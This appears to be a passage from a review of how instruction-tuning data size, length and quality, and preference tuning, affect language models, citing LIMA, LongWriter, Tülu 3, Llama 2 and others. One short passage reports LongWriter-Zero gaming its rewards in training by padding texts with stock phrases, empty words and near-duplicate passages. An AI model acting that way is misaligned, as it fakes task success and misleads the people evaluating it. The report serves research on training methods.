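A text half as long as requested scores 50, and one less than a third as long scores zero. For GLM-4-9B, the results on requests for more than 4,000 words were:

| Fine-tuning data | Length score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
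| General examples only | 0 | 71.9 |
| General examples and 6,000 from AgentWrite | 80.3 | 77.3 |
| General examples and 6,000 long texts from pre-training data | 0 | 69.9 |

The last row comes from a cheaper method, in which a model selects existing long texts and writes an instruction to fit each one. This addition was the same size as the other, and its texts were also 2,000 to 32,000 words long, but only the other lifted the limit. Long responses alone were therefore not enough. Bai and colleagues blame messy web text and instructions that did not resemble real requests.

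Full post-training did not prevent this problem at the time. On the same requests, GPT-4o had a length score of 5.6 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 26.0. In LongWriter, a small, targeted addition therefore beat much larger general training, but this is not an example of small-data alignment, since the 6,000 long examples were added to 180,000 others.

The new models also had a limit, at 10,000 to 20,000 words. Bai and colleagues think this is probably because fewer than 100 of the models' training texts reached 20,000 words.

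### Reinforcement learning for long writing

*LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) used rewards instead of example answers to train the base model Qwen2.5-32B to write long texts. For each request, a model estimated a suitable range of word counts, and texts within that range earned the full length reward. A second reward came from a model trained on human preferences about writing. A third required a planning section followed by the answer, and penalised repetition. Training used the average of the three rescaled rewards. The final run had 150 steps with 32 prompts each, or at most 4,800 different prompts. That is fewer than LongWriter's 6,000 examples, although the model attempted each prompt several times.

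For comparison, the team fine-tuned the same base model on LongWriter's examples and other writing data. WritingBench scores texts from 1 to 10. Arena-Write gives an Elo rating, which rises as a model wins more comparisons with a fixed set of rivals:

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | WritingBench | Arena-Write |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.08 | 964 |
| Reinforcement learning without planning | 8.04 | 668 |
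| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.12 | 1221 |
| More pre-training, then reinforcement learning with planning | 8.69 | 1447 |

In Wu and colleagues' table, reinforcement learning without planning did worse than SFT on both tests, and with planning it was barely ahead on WritingBench. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that reinforcement learning clearly beats SFT. The largest gain on WritingBench came after another 30 billion tokens of pre-training on books, reports and other long texts. SFT gained little from that extra pre-training, and its Arena-Write rating rose only from 964 to 971.

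Planning alone may not solve the problem either. When Bai and colleagues added AgentWrite's plans to their SFT examples, the length score rose slightly and quality fell slightly. The planning in LongWriter-Zero may have worked better because it was trained with rewards.

The Arena-Write ratings should be treated with some caution because the judge was Qwen2.5-72B, the model the team had adapted into its writing reward. But human annotators also preferred LongWriter-Zero to DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, so the improvement is probably real. The improvement in length alone was small. LongWriter-Zero had an overall length score of 84.2 on LongBench-Write, compared with 82.6 for the much smaller GLM-4-9B after SFT on LongWriter's examples followed by DPO.

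During training, the model also learned to exploit its rewards. It started stories with stock phrases such as "Early morning", added impressive words that contributed nothing, and reached the required length by repeating passages with small changes.

### Keeping to the instructions throughout

A long text gives a model more chances to break a rule. If a model told to avoid commas has a 1% chance of using one in each sentence, independently of the others, it will get through 20 sentences without a comma 82% of the time, but through 300 only 5% of the time. Good results on IFEval are therefore weak evidence that a model can obey the same instruction for several thousand words.

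The long-writing tests only roughly measure whether a model follows detailed instructions throughout a text. WritingBench has 1,200 prompts, each with its own five criteria, and reports separate results for style, format and length requirements. A small judge model, which agrees with people 83% of the time, scores the text on each criterion. But a score for a whole text doesn't show whether the model stopped following an instruction halfway through. LongBench-Write measures length exactly and uses a judge to score general quality.

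Bai and colleagues also checked whether their models' long texts were coherent. Two other language models predicted the later parts of these texts better than the earlier parts, which suggests that the later parts built on what came before. A text can be coherent in this way without following the user's instructions.

### Too few examples or the wrong ones?

The best evidence on small datasets and detailed instructions comes from an appendix to the LIMA paper. In early experiments, LIMA often failed when a prompt specified the structure of the answer, such as a bulleted summary or an article with certain elements. Zhou and colleagues added six training examples with such requirements, including a product page with sections for highlights, a description and directions for use.

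Another test prompt was a request for a coffee shop marketing plan with five named parts. Without the six added training examples, LIMA wrote an executive summary for an imaginary café and ignored the requested parts. With those examples, it wrote all five parts under the right headings, although the training set contained no marketing plans. The paper reports great improvement on "a few questions" and prints two of them, but it gives no scores, so the size of the effect is unknown. The result still counts against the idea that any thousand good examples are enough, because LIMA had not learned to follow such a detailed request from the rest of its carefully chosen set.

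In most of these experiments, the training data lacked the right kind of example. That explains why six structured answers could help LIMA, and why 6,000 long answers enabled a model to write at length when 180,000 ordinary ones had not. The number of examples of each kind still matters. Conifer's scores were still rising at 5,000 examples, and LongWriter's models stopped writing at roughly the length where training examples became scarce.

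A set of 1,000 examples could include some long texts and some structured answers, but covering precise constraints would be much harder. Six examples for each of IFBench's 58 constraint types would take up 348 of the 1,000, and the results on words and sentences suggest that six would be far too few.

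## Length, quality and number of instruction examples

When LIMA beat a model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, it was natural to conclude that good examples matter more than many examples. But the two datasets differ in several ways at once, and "good data" can refer to any of these properties:

- response length, the number of tokens in the example answers
- response quality, or how correct, helpful and well written the answers are, which researchers usually estimate from upvotes or a model's score
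- prompt diversity, the range of subjects and tasks that the prompts cover
- the number of examples

LIMA's answers are longer than Alpaca's, and people wrote most of them. An OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's answers, which include wrong answers, empty answers and replies to impossible requests, such as generating an image. LIMA's win over Alpaca does not show which of these differences mattered.

### LIMA's tests on a 7B model

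Zhou and colleagues tried to separate the effects of diversity, quality and number. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on different datasets, sampled five responses to each test prompt, and had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) grade their helpfulness from 1 to 6. They used at least 2,000 examples because training a model of this size on 1,000 was less stable.

To test the effect of diversity, Zhou and colleagues compared 2,000 training examples from Stack Exchange with 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a how-to question. The model trained on Stack Exchange scored significantly higher. They acknowledge that the two sites also differ in other ways. One is length, but it probably doesn't explain the result, since wikiHow answers in the LIMA set are more than three times as long as Stack Exchange ones.

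To test quality, LIMA compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered Stack Exchange answers, and the model trained on filtered answers scored half a point higher. The filters also selected answers by length and use of the first person, so some of the gain may come from length or tone.

To test the effect of the number of examples, Zhou and colleagues kept doubling their sample of filtered Stack Exchange data until it was 16 times its original size, but the scores stayed flat. They concluded that adding examples may not help unless the prompts also become more diverse.

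The flat curve is good evidence that more Stack Exchange answers do not make a chatbot seem more helpful. It is weak evidence about other kinds of data, because a larger sample from one source mostly contains more of the same task. If the team took the top-scoring questions first, as they did for LIMA, the larger sets also included less popular questions, and quality may have fallen as the sets grew.

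The grading scale is also a problem. To earn the top grade, a response had to use headings, bullet points or numbered lists that made it easy to follow, but none of the six grade descriptions mentions whether the information is correct. A model that had become better at arithmetic could easily have received the same score. The Vicuna models showed this pattern when their MMLU accuracy rose but their scores from GPT-4 stayed flat.

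### The 1,000 longest answers

AlpaGasus, a 2023 project, used a model instead of human curators to select training examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored each Alpaca example from 1 to 5, and the roughly 9,000 that scored at least 4.5 made a better training set than all 52,000.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), who also tested URIAL on MT-Bench, tried a much cruder method in *Long Is More for Alignment*, selecting the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. They fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 2 7B on this set, on LIMA's 1,000 examples, on the 1,000 that AlpaGasus's method scored highest, and on all of Alpaca. GPT-4 compared the models' responses to 1,030 instructions from five test sets, with each pair presented in both orders.

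The model trained on the longest answers beat the LIMA model in 46.3% of comparisons and lost 28.3%, with the rest tied. It also beat the other two models, and the results were similar with Google's PaLM 2 as a second judge. Most of its training examples had a quality score of only 3.5 from GPT-3.5 Turbo, so AlpaGasus would have excluded them.

Results on standard benchmarks were less consistent. These are the win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, without the later correction for length:

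| Training set | Examples | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B v0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 52,000 | 2.74 | 3.90 | 3.42 |
| AlpaGasus, highest scores | 1,000 | 2.69 | 4.87 | 4.91 |
| LIMA | 1,000 | 2.74 | 5.64 | 6.76 |
| Alpaca, longest | 1,000 | 3.16 | 4.80 | 7.13 |
| Alpaca, longest, rewritten | 1,000 | 6.00 | 8.44 | 11.74 |
| The same with NEFTune | 1,000 | 7.88 | 8.76 | 11.94 |

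And these are the MT-Bench scores out of 10:

| Training set | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B v0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 3.74 | 5.40 | 5.35 |
| AlpaGasus, highest scores | 3.63 | 4.70 | 6.06 |
| LIMA | 3.95 | 5.18 | 6.18 |
| Alpaca, longest | 3.96 | 5.32 | 5.80 |
| Alpaca, longest, rewritten | 4.18 | 6.09 | 6.00 |
| The same with NEFTune | 4.28 | 5.98 | 6.18 |

Overall, models trained on the unedited longest answers did about as well as those trained on LIMA. They did worse on AlpacaEval and in direct comparisons when the base model was Llama 2 13B, and on MT-Bench when it was Mistral 7B. Many of these gaps are too small to mean much on their own.

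Rewriting the answers made a bigger difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo critiqued each of the 1,000 responses, then wrote a better version with the same content, adjusting the detail and adding bullet points where useful. Models trained on the rewritten set beat those trained on LIMA in 59.9% of comparisons and lost in 20.2%, averaged over the three base models. NEFTune, a training method that adds random noise to the model's input, raised Llama 2 7B's win rate further, well past that of Llama 2 chat 7B, which had also had preference tuning. The rewriting still relied on full post-training, though, because GPT-3.5 Turbo had been through it.

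The set that beat LIMA also has 1,000 examples, so the study is evidence against the need for careful curation but gives no reason to think 1,000 examples are too few. It supports small datasets too, at least when the alternative is more Alpaca data. Llama 2 7B scored 3.74 on MT-Bench whether it was fine-tuned on 1,000 random Alpaca examples or all 52,000.

The benefit of choosing by length depended on the dataset. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the longest 1,000 Alpaca examples beat a random 1,000 by 72.1% to 9.9%. On Evol-Instruct, whose examples are already better, the margin was only 39.7% to 31.2%. Choosing Evol-Instruct examples by quality score gave a slightly higher AlpacaEval win rate than choosing by length, 4.32 against 4.09.

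### Did the judges just like long answers?

Model judges tend to favour long responses, so Zhao and colleagues ran several checks. LIMA's training answers are on average more than twice as long as the longest Alpaca answers, but the models trained on the two sets wrote responses of similar length in the direct comparisons. On AlpacaEval, the responses of the model trained on the longest Alpaca answers were about a third longer than the LIMA model's.

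In another check, doubling the maximum response length raised the best Llama 2 7B model's average length from 1,801 to 2,478 but left its win rate almost unchanged, at 7.83. However, a higher limit only affects responses that would have hit the old one, and many of those were probably rambling, so making them longer is unlikely to improve a judge's rating.

The best check used prompts to even out answer lengths on Mistral 7B. When asked for several paragraphs, the full-Alpaca model averaged 197 tokens against 184 for the longest-answer model, and both judges still preferred the longest-answer model. The AlpaGasus comparison, at 143 tokens against 158, gave the same result. In a human study, participants told to ignore length preferred the longest-answer model to the full-Alpaca model 71.0% of the time, over 425 judgements.

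These results make it unlikely that length alone explains the wins over Alpaca and AlpaGasus. Neither the equal-length tests nor the human study included LIMA, so length bias is harder to rule out for the 46.3% figure.

The sample responses suggest that the judges sometimes had better reasons than length for preferring the model trained on the longest answers. Asked to plan a five-day trip to Switzerland, the LIMA model repeatedly listed the same restaurants and ran out of space before finishing. The longest-answer model recommended a cheese that does not exist, but it planned all five days in readable prose.

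### Accuracy, and the missing mathematics test

Zhao and colleagues also gave the Llama 2 7B models tests with definite answers, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. The base model averaged 53.1%, and the model trained on the longest answers scored about a point higher. The model trained on LIMA averaged 55.9%, and the one trained on the rewritten set averaged 56.4%. LIMA's hand-picked answers therefore led to higher accuracy than the unedited long ones, even though GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the long ones.

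The evaluation left out two tests that normally belong to this group. It excluded HellaSwag because some of its questions also appear in LIMA's wikiHow examples, and GSM8K because every model did too badly for the scores to be useful.

Excluding GSM8K is a reasonable way to compare the datasets, but it removes the test most likely to count against all of them. Other studies fine-tuned the same base model to between 41% and 50% on GSM8K with about 7,500 suitable examples, so the failure shows a gap in the training data. LIMA's curation, selection for length and Alpaca's larger set of 52,000 general examples all failed to fill that gap.

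Training on only 1,000 examples also compared less favorably when the full dataset was of higher quality. Mistral 7B scored 7.22 on MT-Bench after training on all of OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of about a million examples from 16 sources, and 6.83 after training on the 1,000 longest. Keeping the mix of sources, by taking the longest examples from each in proportion to its size, raised the score to 6.97. Both losses are small given that the model trained on about a thousandth of the data.

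### Random samples from very large pools

Most methods for choosing instruction data were developed on pools of tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested six of them on OpenHermes 2.5 and on 440,000 English conversations from WildChat. Each method picked 10,000 examples, and the paper compared the results with those from five random samples of the same size.

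None of the methods significantly outperformed random selection on either pool, with Llama 3 8B or Qwen2 7B as the base model. One method took five to seven days on eight processors to select the data. Diddee and Ippolito (2024) likewise found in *Chasing Random* that selection methods often fail to beat random samples consistently, and that selecting the data can cost more than training on all of it.

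If a random 10,000 does as well as a careful 10,000, the remaining question is how it compares with the whole pool. The GSM8K results show how much the answer varies:

| Base model | Pool | No fine-tuning | Five random samples of 10,000 | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | OpenHermes | 55.1 | 53.9 to 59.7 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | WildChat | 55.1 | 52.6 to 60.3 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | OpenHermes | 72.4 | 81.7 to 83.5 | 80.1 |
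| Qwen2 7B | WildChat | 72.4 | 80.4 to 82.6 | 80.8 |

Only one combination of dataset and base model benefited from the extra data, gaining at least 13 points. OpenHermes includes a large set of mathematics problems, while WildChat consists of whatever people asked ChatGPT. Qwen2 7B was already much better at mathematics before fine-tuning, and 10,000 examples were enough to bring out that ability. The extra data helped when it covered a skill that the base model was still weak at.

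Other tests followed different patterns. On IFEval, the whole pool beat all five random samples in every combination, usually by a few points. MMLU scores hardly depended on the amount of data and stayed slightly below the base models' own scores. (The larger sets also gave the models many more weight updates, so not all of the gains need come from the variety of examples.)

Xia and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than quality when data comes from many sources. To test this, they sorted OpenHermes into clusters of similar examples and used four quality-based methods to select examples within each cluster. The weakest method improved by 3.2 points on Qwen2 and 4.9 on Llama 3. Five of the other six results changed by less than a point, so clustering mainly helped a method that had been choosing a very unbalanced set.

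Choosing by length within clusters worked better. With examples chosen this way from OpenHermes, Llama 3 8B averaged 56.2, higher than with any other selection method or random sample. With examples from WildChat it averaged 55.5, compared with 54.6 for the whole pool. This is evidence that long answers also help on tests with definite answers, though on Qwen2 the method did no better than random selection. It also did not make up for the missing mathematics data, since Llama 3 8B still scored only 61.3 on GSM8K with the OpenHermes selection.

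### Choosing data for several skills at once

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, found a selection method that beat random sampling. The method, RDS+, selects training examples that resemble a few sample questions from each skill the model should learn. They applied it to a pool of 5.8 million examples from the sources used for Tülu 2, an earlier open assistant.

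To compare two texts, RDS+ runs each through a language model and averages the vectors $h_i$ that the last layer produces for its $L$ tokens. Later tokens get more weight, because their vectors reflect more of the text:

$$e = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{\sum_{j=1}^{L} j}$$

The score for a training example $d$ and a sample question $v$ is the cosine similarity of their averages, which is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. The method then cycles through the skills, taking the best remaining example for each. Averaging the scores across skills worked worse because some skills, such as mathematics, tend to get higher scores and would crowd out the rest.

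The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and averaged its scores on seven tests, including GSM8K, coding and AlpacaEval. With 326,000 examples, the model averaged 50.9 when RDS+ selected the data, 49.5 with Tülu 2's human-designed mixture, and 47.5 with a random sample balanced across sources. Training on the whole pool gave almost the same average as training on the 6% that RDS+ selected, but RDS+ did better than the whole pool when it selected more than a million examples. Much of the pool was redundant or harmful, but the best dataset was a thousand times the size of LIMA's.

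A narrower experiment is more favourable to small datasets. Ivison and colleagues also trained seven models, each on 10,000 examples chosen for one test. Their average was 50.5, close to the 50.9 of the single model trained on 326,000 examples, although each specialised model had to do well on only one test.

Choosing data for one kind of test can badly hurt scores on others. IFD, a method that favours examples whose answers are hard to predict from the instruction, raised the score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval to 57.4, against 45.6 for RDS+. But its average over all seven tests was only 35.7, so a team that measured chat quality alone would have picked the wrong dataset for a general assistant.

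The same thing happened with a newer pool and Llama 3.1 8B. RDS+ with sample questions from all seven tests averaged 76.1. Using sample questions from Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, instead raised AlpacaEval from 80.2 to 84.5 but lowered the average to 67.3. On the older pool, the Arena-Hard questions had lowered the average by only half a point, so the size of the drop depends on the data available.

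RDS+ and random samples of the same size also beat the official Tülu 3 mixture, which averaged 73.3. The official mixture includes data on safety and precise instructions, which none of the seven tests measured, so its lower average does not make it a poor mixture.

### What each part of a mixture adds

The developers of Tülu 3 measured those skills directly. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes how they found the best data for each skill separately, combined it, and kept adjusting the mixture to help whichever skills lagged. They then removed one part at a time from the final 939,000 examples and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B again:

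| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 76.2 | 31.5 | 72.8 | 12.4 | 93.1 |
| Without mathematics data | 64.1 | 23.5 | 70.6 | 12.0 | 93.5 |
| Without persona data | 76.8 | 30.1 | 53.6 | 13.5 | 93.9 |
| Without WildChat | 75.8 | 31.8 | 70.1 | 7.5 | 95.2 |
| Without safety data | 76.9 | 32.6 | 71.0 | 12.4 | 74.7 |

"Persona" data consists of synthetic mathematics, coding and instruction-following prompts, each written from the viewpoint of an invented person. Only about 30,000 of these examples, 3% of the mixture, were for precise instructions. But removing the persona data lowered the IFEval score by 19 points, even though about 70% of the mixture remained.

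In each row, most of the damage falls on one or two skills. This suggests a rough model of why adding data sometimes helps and sometimes doesn't. Suppose a test suite covers $K$ skills, and $D_k$ of the training examples teach skill $k$. If skills barely affect one another, the average score is

$$\bar S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} S_k(D_k)$$

where each $S_k$ rises and then levels off at its own rate. Adding Stack Exchange answers raises $D_k$ only for skills that a chat grader may already consider saturated, so the curve is flat. Adding mathematics raises a different term, but only a suite with a mathematics test will detect it. The model is too simple, because skills do interact, as when LLaMA 7B became a poor chatbot after training only on mathematics. Still, it explains how LIMA's flat curve and Tülu 3's gains can both be right.

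Tülu 3's average kept rising up to the full mixture. The team stopped there because it wanted to save other prompts for preference tuning, so this was not a sign of saturation. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, fine-tuned the same base model on the full mixture and on a sample of about 100,000 that kept its proportions:

| Test | Base model | 100,000 examples | Full mixture |
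|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 12.5 | 66.0 | 74.1 |
| GSM8K | 50.6 | 65.9 | 74.4 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 34.8 | 50.6 | 58.5 |
| MMLU | 65.0 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.2 | 50.8 | 46.4 |

The last 840,000 examples raised scores on instruction following, mathematics and coding by about eight points each. They did not improve scores on knowledge, and they lowered those on TruthfulQA, a drop that *Tulu 3* also reports. Testing only knowledge and TruthfulQA would have made the smaller set look better.

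Djuhera and colleagues then tried to improve on the mixture. They took samples from Tülu 3's data and from SmolTalk, a more conversational dataset, and kept only the examples that a model rated highest. On Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting 80,000 examples did worse on coding than an unfiltered 100,000 from either dataset. The filter had removed many requests for information, which fell to 12% of the set from 20% in SmolTalk and 25% in Tülu 3. Adding back 3,000 examples from neglected categories, with slightly lower ratings, raised GSM8K by 2.8 points and HumanEval by 2.5. (On HumanEval that is only four problems.)

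At full scale, the paper's recipe produced 808,000 examples, 14% fewer than Tülu 3's mixture. It averaged 51.6 across 14 benchmarks, compared with 50.3 for that mixture. The paper credits quality over quantity, but its results support a more limited claim, since the same kind of filtering on a tenth of the data averaged only 48.6. Careful selection saved about a seventh of the examples, far short of cutting the set to a thousand.

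### Open recipes in 2026

Recent open models filter their training examples but still use large numbers of them. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), on a family of Portuguese models, applied a quality threshold of 4.5, the same as AlpaGasus, to every type of data except general instruction following, which makes up 80% of the final set. The whole set has about 874 million tokens, over a thousand times as many as LIMA's. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) lists training data for mathematics, coding, science, software engineering, tool use, dialogue, creative writing, role-play and safety. Its model did best after about one and a half passes through the data, while LIMA trained for 15.

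Developers also put a lot of work into coverage. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes trial training runs to find a mixture that balances different abilities. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) sorts its examples into 1,511 narrow categories and adds 116,600 synthetic ones where the model is weak. The final set has about 3.16 million examples for a model with only 0.3 billion parameters. LIMA's 1,000 examples would be fewer than one per category.

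These recipes are weaker evidence than the controlled experiments, because developers with plenty of data have little reason to test how much of it they need. A model this small also probably learned less in pre-training than LLaMA 65B did, so it may need more examples.

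## What preference data adds

The Tülu 3 team stopped adding instruction examples while scores were still rising, partly to save prompts for preference tuning. Most of the evidence so far concerns example responses, but developers of released assistants also train on hundreds of thousands, and sometimes millions, of comparisons between responses.

### What a comparison can teach

An SFT example shows a model one good response. Training makes that response more probable, and makes others less probable only because probabilities must sum to one. If a model tends to invent references, an example without references does little to discourage this. Training on a comparison between two of the model's own outputs, one with an invented reference and one without, discourages this directly.

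Comparisons also get around the limits of the people who write examples. Meta's *Llama 2* paper (2023) reports that even proficient annotators vary a lot in how they write, so SFT teaches a model their poor answers along with their good ones. The best annotators' writing also limits what the model can learn. But people can often recognise a better answer than they could write themselves. When Meta's team compared 180 handwritten examples with the SFT model's outputs, the outputs were often just as good, so the team moved its annotation effort towards comparisons.

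Meta's team got better results by setting aside millions of third-party examples and using fewer, better ones, and it stopped after writing 27,540. That is consistent with LIMA's results, but the team then collected more than 1.4 million preference comparisons.

### Two ways to train on comparisons

In RLHF, reinforcement learning looks for a language model $\pi$ that maximises the reward model's score $r$, minus a penalty for drift:

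$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new model has drifted from it, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. In the usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reward model scores responses the language model has just generated, so the language model can learn from responses no annotator has seen.

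DPO reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the best possible solution for a given reward has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that depends only on the language model's own probabilities:

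$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho_w - \log \rho_l]\big), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

Here $\rho_w$ is the ratio of the preferred response's current probability to its probability before this stage, and $\rho_l$ is the same ratio for the rejected response.

Take the earlier question about the original price of a discounted jacket. Suppose the SFT model gives one particular correct solution 10% of the time and one particular wrong solution 30% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) \approx 0.69$. If training raises the correct solution to 20% and cuts the wrong one to 10%, the loss becomes

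$$-\log \sigma\big(0.1 \times (\ln 2 - \ln \tfrac{1}{3})\big) \approx 0.61$$

DPO can teach a model to avoid a wrong answer without making the correct one more likely, because the loss depends only on how their probabilities change relative to each other. The loss would be the same if the correct solution fell to 5% and the wrong one to 2.5%. The correct solution would then be less likely than before, and 92.5% of the probability would belong to responses that nobody had compared.

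*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO and found that it matched or outperformed existing RLHF algorithms with almost no tuning of its settings. In *Tülu 3* (2024), Lambert, Morrison and colleagues got mixed results when they trained an early SFT model, with an average score of 55.7, on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Standard DPO gave 55.2, and two PPO runs gave 54.5 and 55.5. A version of DPO that divides each log ratio by the length of the response, to counter the bias towards long answers, gave anything from 46.8 to 57.3 depending on the settings, so the same preference data can improve a model or seriously damage it.

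### Llama 2's five rounds

Meta collected its comparisons in weekly batches. An annotator wrote a prompt, saw responses from two versions of the model, chose one, and rated how much better it was. As the chat model improved, its answers became less like those the reward model had been trained to score, so the team kept collecting comparisons of the latest versions' outputs. Including open datasets, Meta had 2.9 million comparisons in total.

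The team trained five successive versions this way. For the first four, the 70B model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the team fine-tuned on the ones the reward model scored highest. This is SFT on the model's own answers, with comparisons used to select them. The fifth version added PPO.

By its third version, Llama 2 chat beat ChatGPT more than half the time according to Meta's own reward models. With GPT-4 as a more neutral judge, the final version won over 60% of comparisons (with ties apparently left out or split). The margin was smaller with human raters, who preferred the 70B model in 36% of comparisons and ChatGPT in 32.5%, and called the other 31.5% ties.

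These results are good evidence that repeated preference tuning makes people like a model's answers more. They don't show how much each batch of comparisons contributed, because the reward model and the prompts also changed, and eventually so did the algorithm. They are also weak evidence about accuracy, since the roughly 4,000 prompts in the human study included no coding or reasoning tasks.

The reward model's accuracy was still rising with more data when Meta stopped adding it. The model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of helpfulness comparisons where they rated one response significantly better, but on only 54.7% where they saw almost no difference.

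### Style and accuracy in Tülu 3

Tülu 3 gives a clearer view of what preference tuning changes, because the team tested the same models before and after DPO:

| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 12.4 → 33.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 | 30.4 → 49.8 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 72.8 → 81.1 | 82.1 → 82.6 | 82.4 → 85.0 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 → 84.3 | 91.1 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 |
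| MATH | 31.5 → 42.0 | 53.7 → 62.3 | 63.4 → 59.9 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 86.2 → 83.9 | 92.9 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.2 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 29.3 → 29.3 | 48.6 → 46.3 | 55.7 → 55.4 |
| Safety | 93.1 → 87.2 | 94.4 → 89.0 | 87.7 → 85.5 |

The largest gain at every model size is on AlpacaEval, but some of it probably reflects style, since the benchmark's correction adjusts only for length. The 8B model also gained 8 points on GSM8K and more than 10 on MATH, where scores depend on the final answer rather than the tone. Factual recall did not improve, coding hardly changed overall, and safety got worse.

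The cause of the mathematics gains is unclear. In Lambert and colleagues' experiments, preference pairs aimed at mathematics and coding did not improve those scores and slightly lowered the average, so the team left them out. In the general pairs that remained, GPT-4o had chosen the preferred responses for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. The 8B model may have learned from these to work more carefully, or it may simply have benefited from seeing more good solutions. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone would help to separate these explanations.

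### More prompts, not more pairs

Tülu 3's final preference sets had 271,409 pairs for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B model. The team took responses from a pool of models, had GPT-4o rate them, and paired the highest-rated one with one of the others. Several scores rose noticeably as the number of different prompts grew.

Making more pairs from the same prompts did not help. UltraFeedback has four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts, so the team could expand it from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by pairing the responses in more ways. The average score stayed about the same, and scores on GSM8K and AlpacaEval fell slightly. Extra answers to the same question had helped in SFT on reasoning traces, but those answers were new, whereas recombining the same four responses added little information.

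Including some responses from the SFT model gave better results than using only other models' responses, which fits the idea that comparisons are most useful when they cover mistakes the model makes. Lambert and colleagues' best mixture beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points on the 8B model and 3.3 on the 70B model. They suspect that the 70B model had less to learn from UltraFeedback because weaker models wrote most of the responses in that dataset.

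The choice of judge made little difference. Five models, from Llama 3.1 70B to GPT-4o, each labelled 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the resulting averages ranged from 56.6 to 57.3.

### Millions of comparisons

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested how far preference data can scale, using votes on Stack Exchange. LIMA had used such votes to find good answers and discard the rest. *WorldPM* instead paired answers to the same question that received different numbers of votes, and trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million of these comparisons.

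The results depended on what the reward model had to judge:

- On pairs where the worse response had a planted error or missed the question, the loss fell as a power law at every model size.
- On questions with a correct answer, the 72B model improved on all six tests, the 7B model on only two, and the 1.5B model on none.
- On pairs labelled by human or model preference, more data did not reduce the loss at any size.

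Part of the reason is that the reward model came to rely less on length as it got more data, while some of the tests still favoured long answers. Early in training, it was right on 82% of pairs where people had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% where they had preferred the shorter one. Most of the improvement from more data was on pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer.

The same training can look finished on one benchmark and unfinished on another. The team had each version of the 72B reward model pick the best of 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The chosen responses scored highest on AlpacaEval after the reward model had trained on 0.6 million comparisons, but kept improving on Arena-Hard until 10 million. Unlike AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard instructs its judge to value concise answers.

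Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 72B model on three ordinary preference datasets, with and without the Stack Exchange training. These are the accuracies at picking the better response, after a correction for style:

| Preference dataset | Votes on Chatbot Arena | Correct MATH answer | Correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 64.8 | 69.9 | 60.8 |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 65.1 | 72.8 | 67.3 |
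| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 68.1 | 79.4 | 72.2 |
| HelpSteer2 after Stack Exchange | 66.7 | 77.2 | 69.3 |
| UltraFeedback after Stack Exchange | 66.9 | 78.2 | 70.2 |
| RLHFlow after Stack Exchange | 68.9 | 83.0 | 73.5 |

Going from 7,000 pairs to 800,000 raised accuracy by about 3 points at predicting votes, but by about 10 on mathematics and code. The datasets differ in content as well as size, so these gains can't be attributed to size alone. Still, the pattern resembles the SFT results, where a model learned the format long before its accuracy levelled off. The Stack Exchange training also helped less with more data, adding 7.2 points on MATH with the smallest dataset and 3.7 with the largest.

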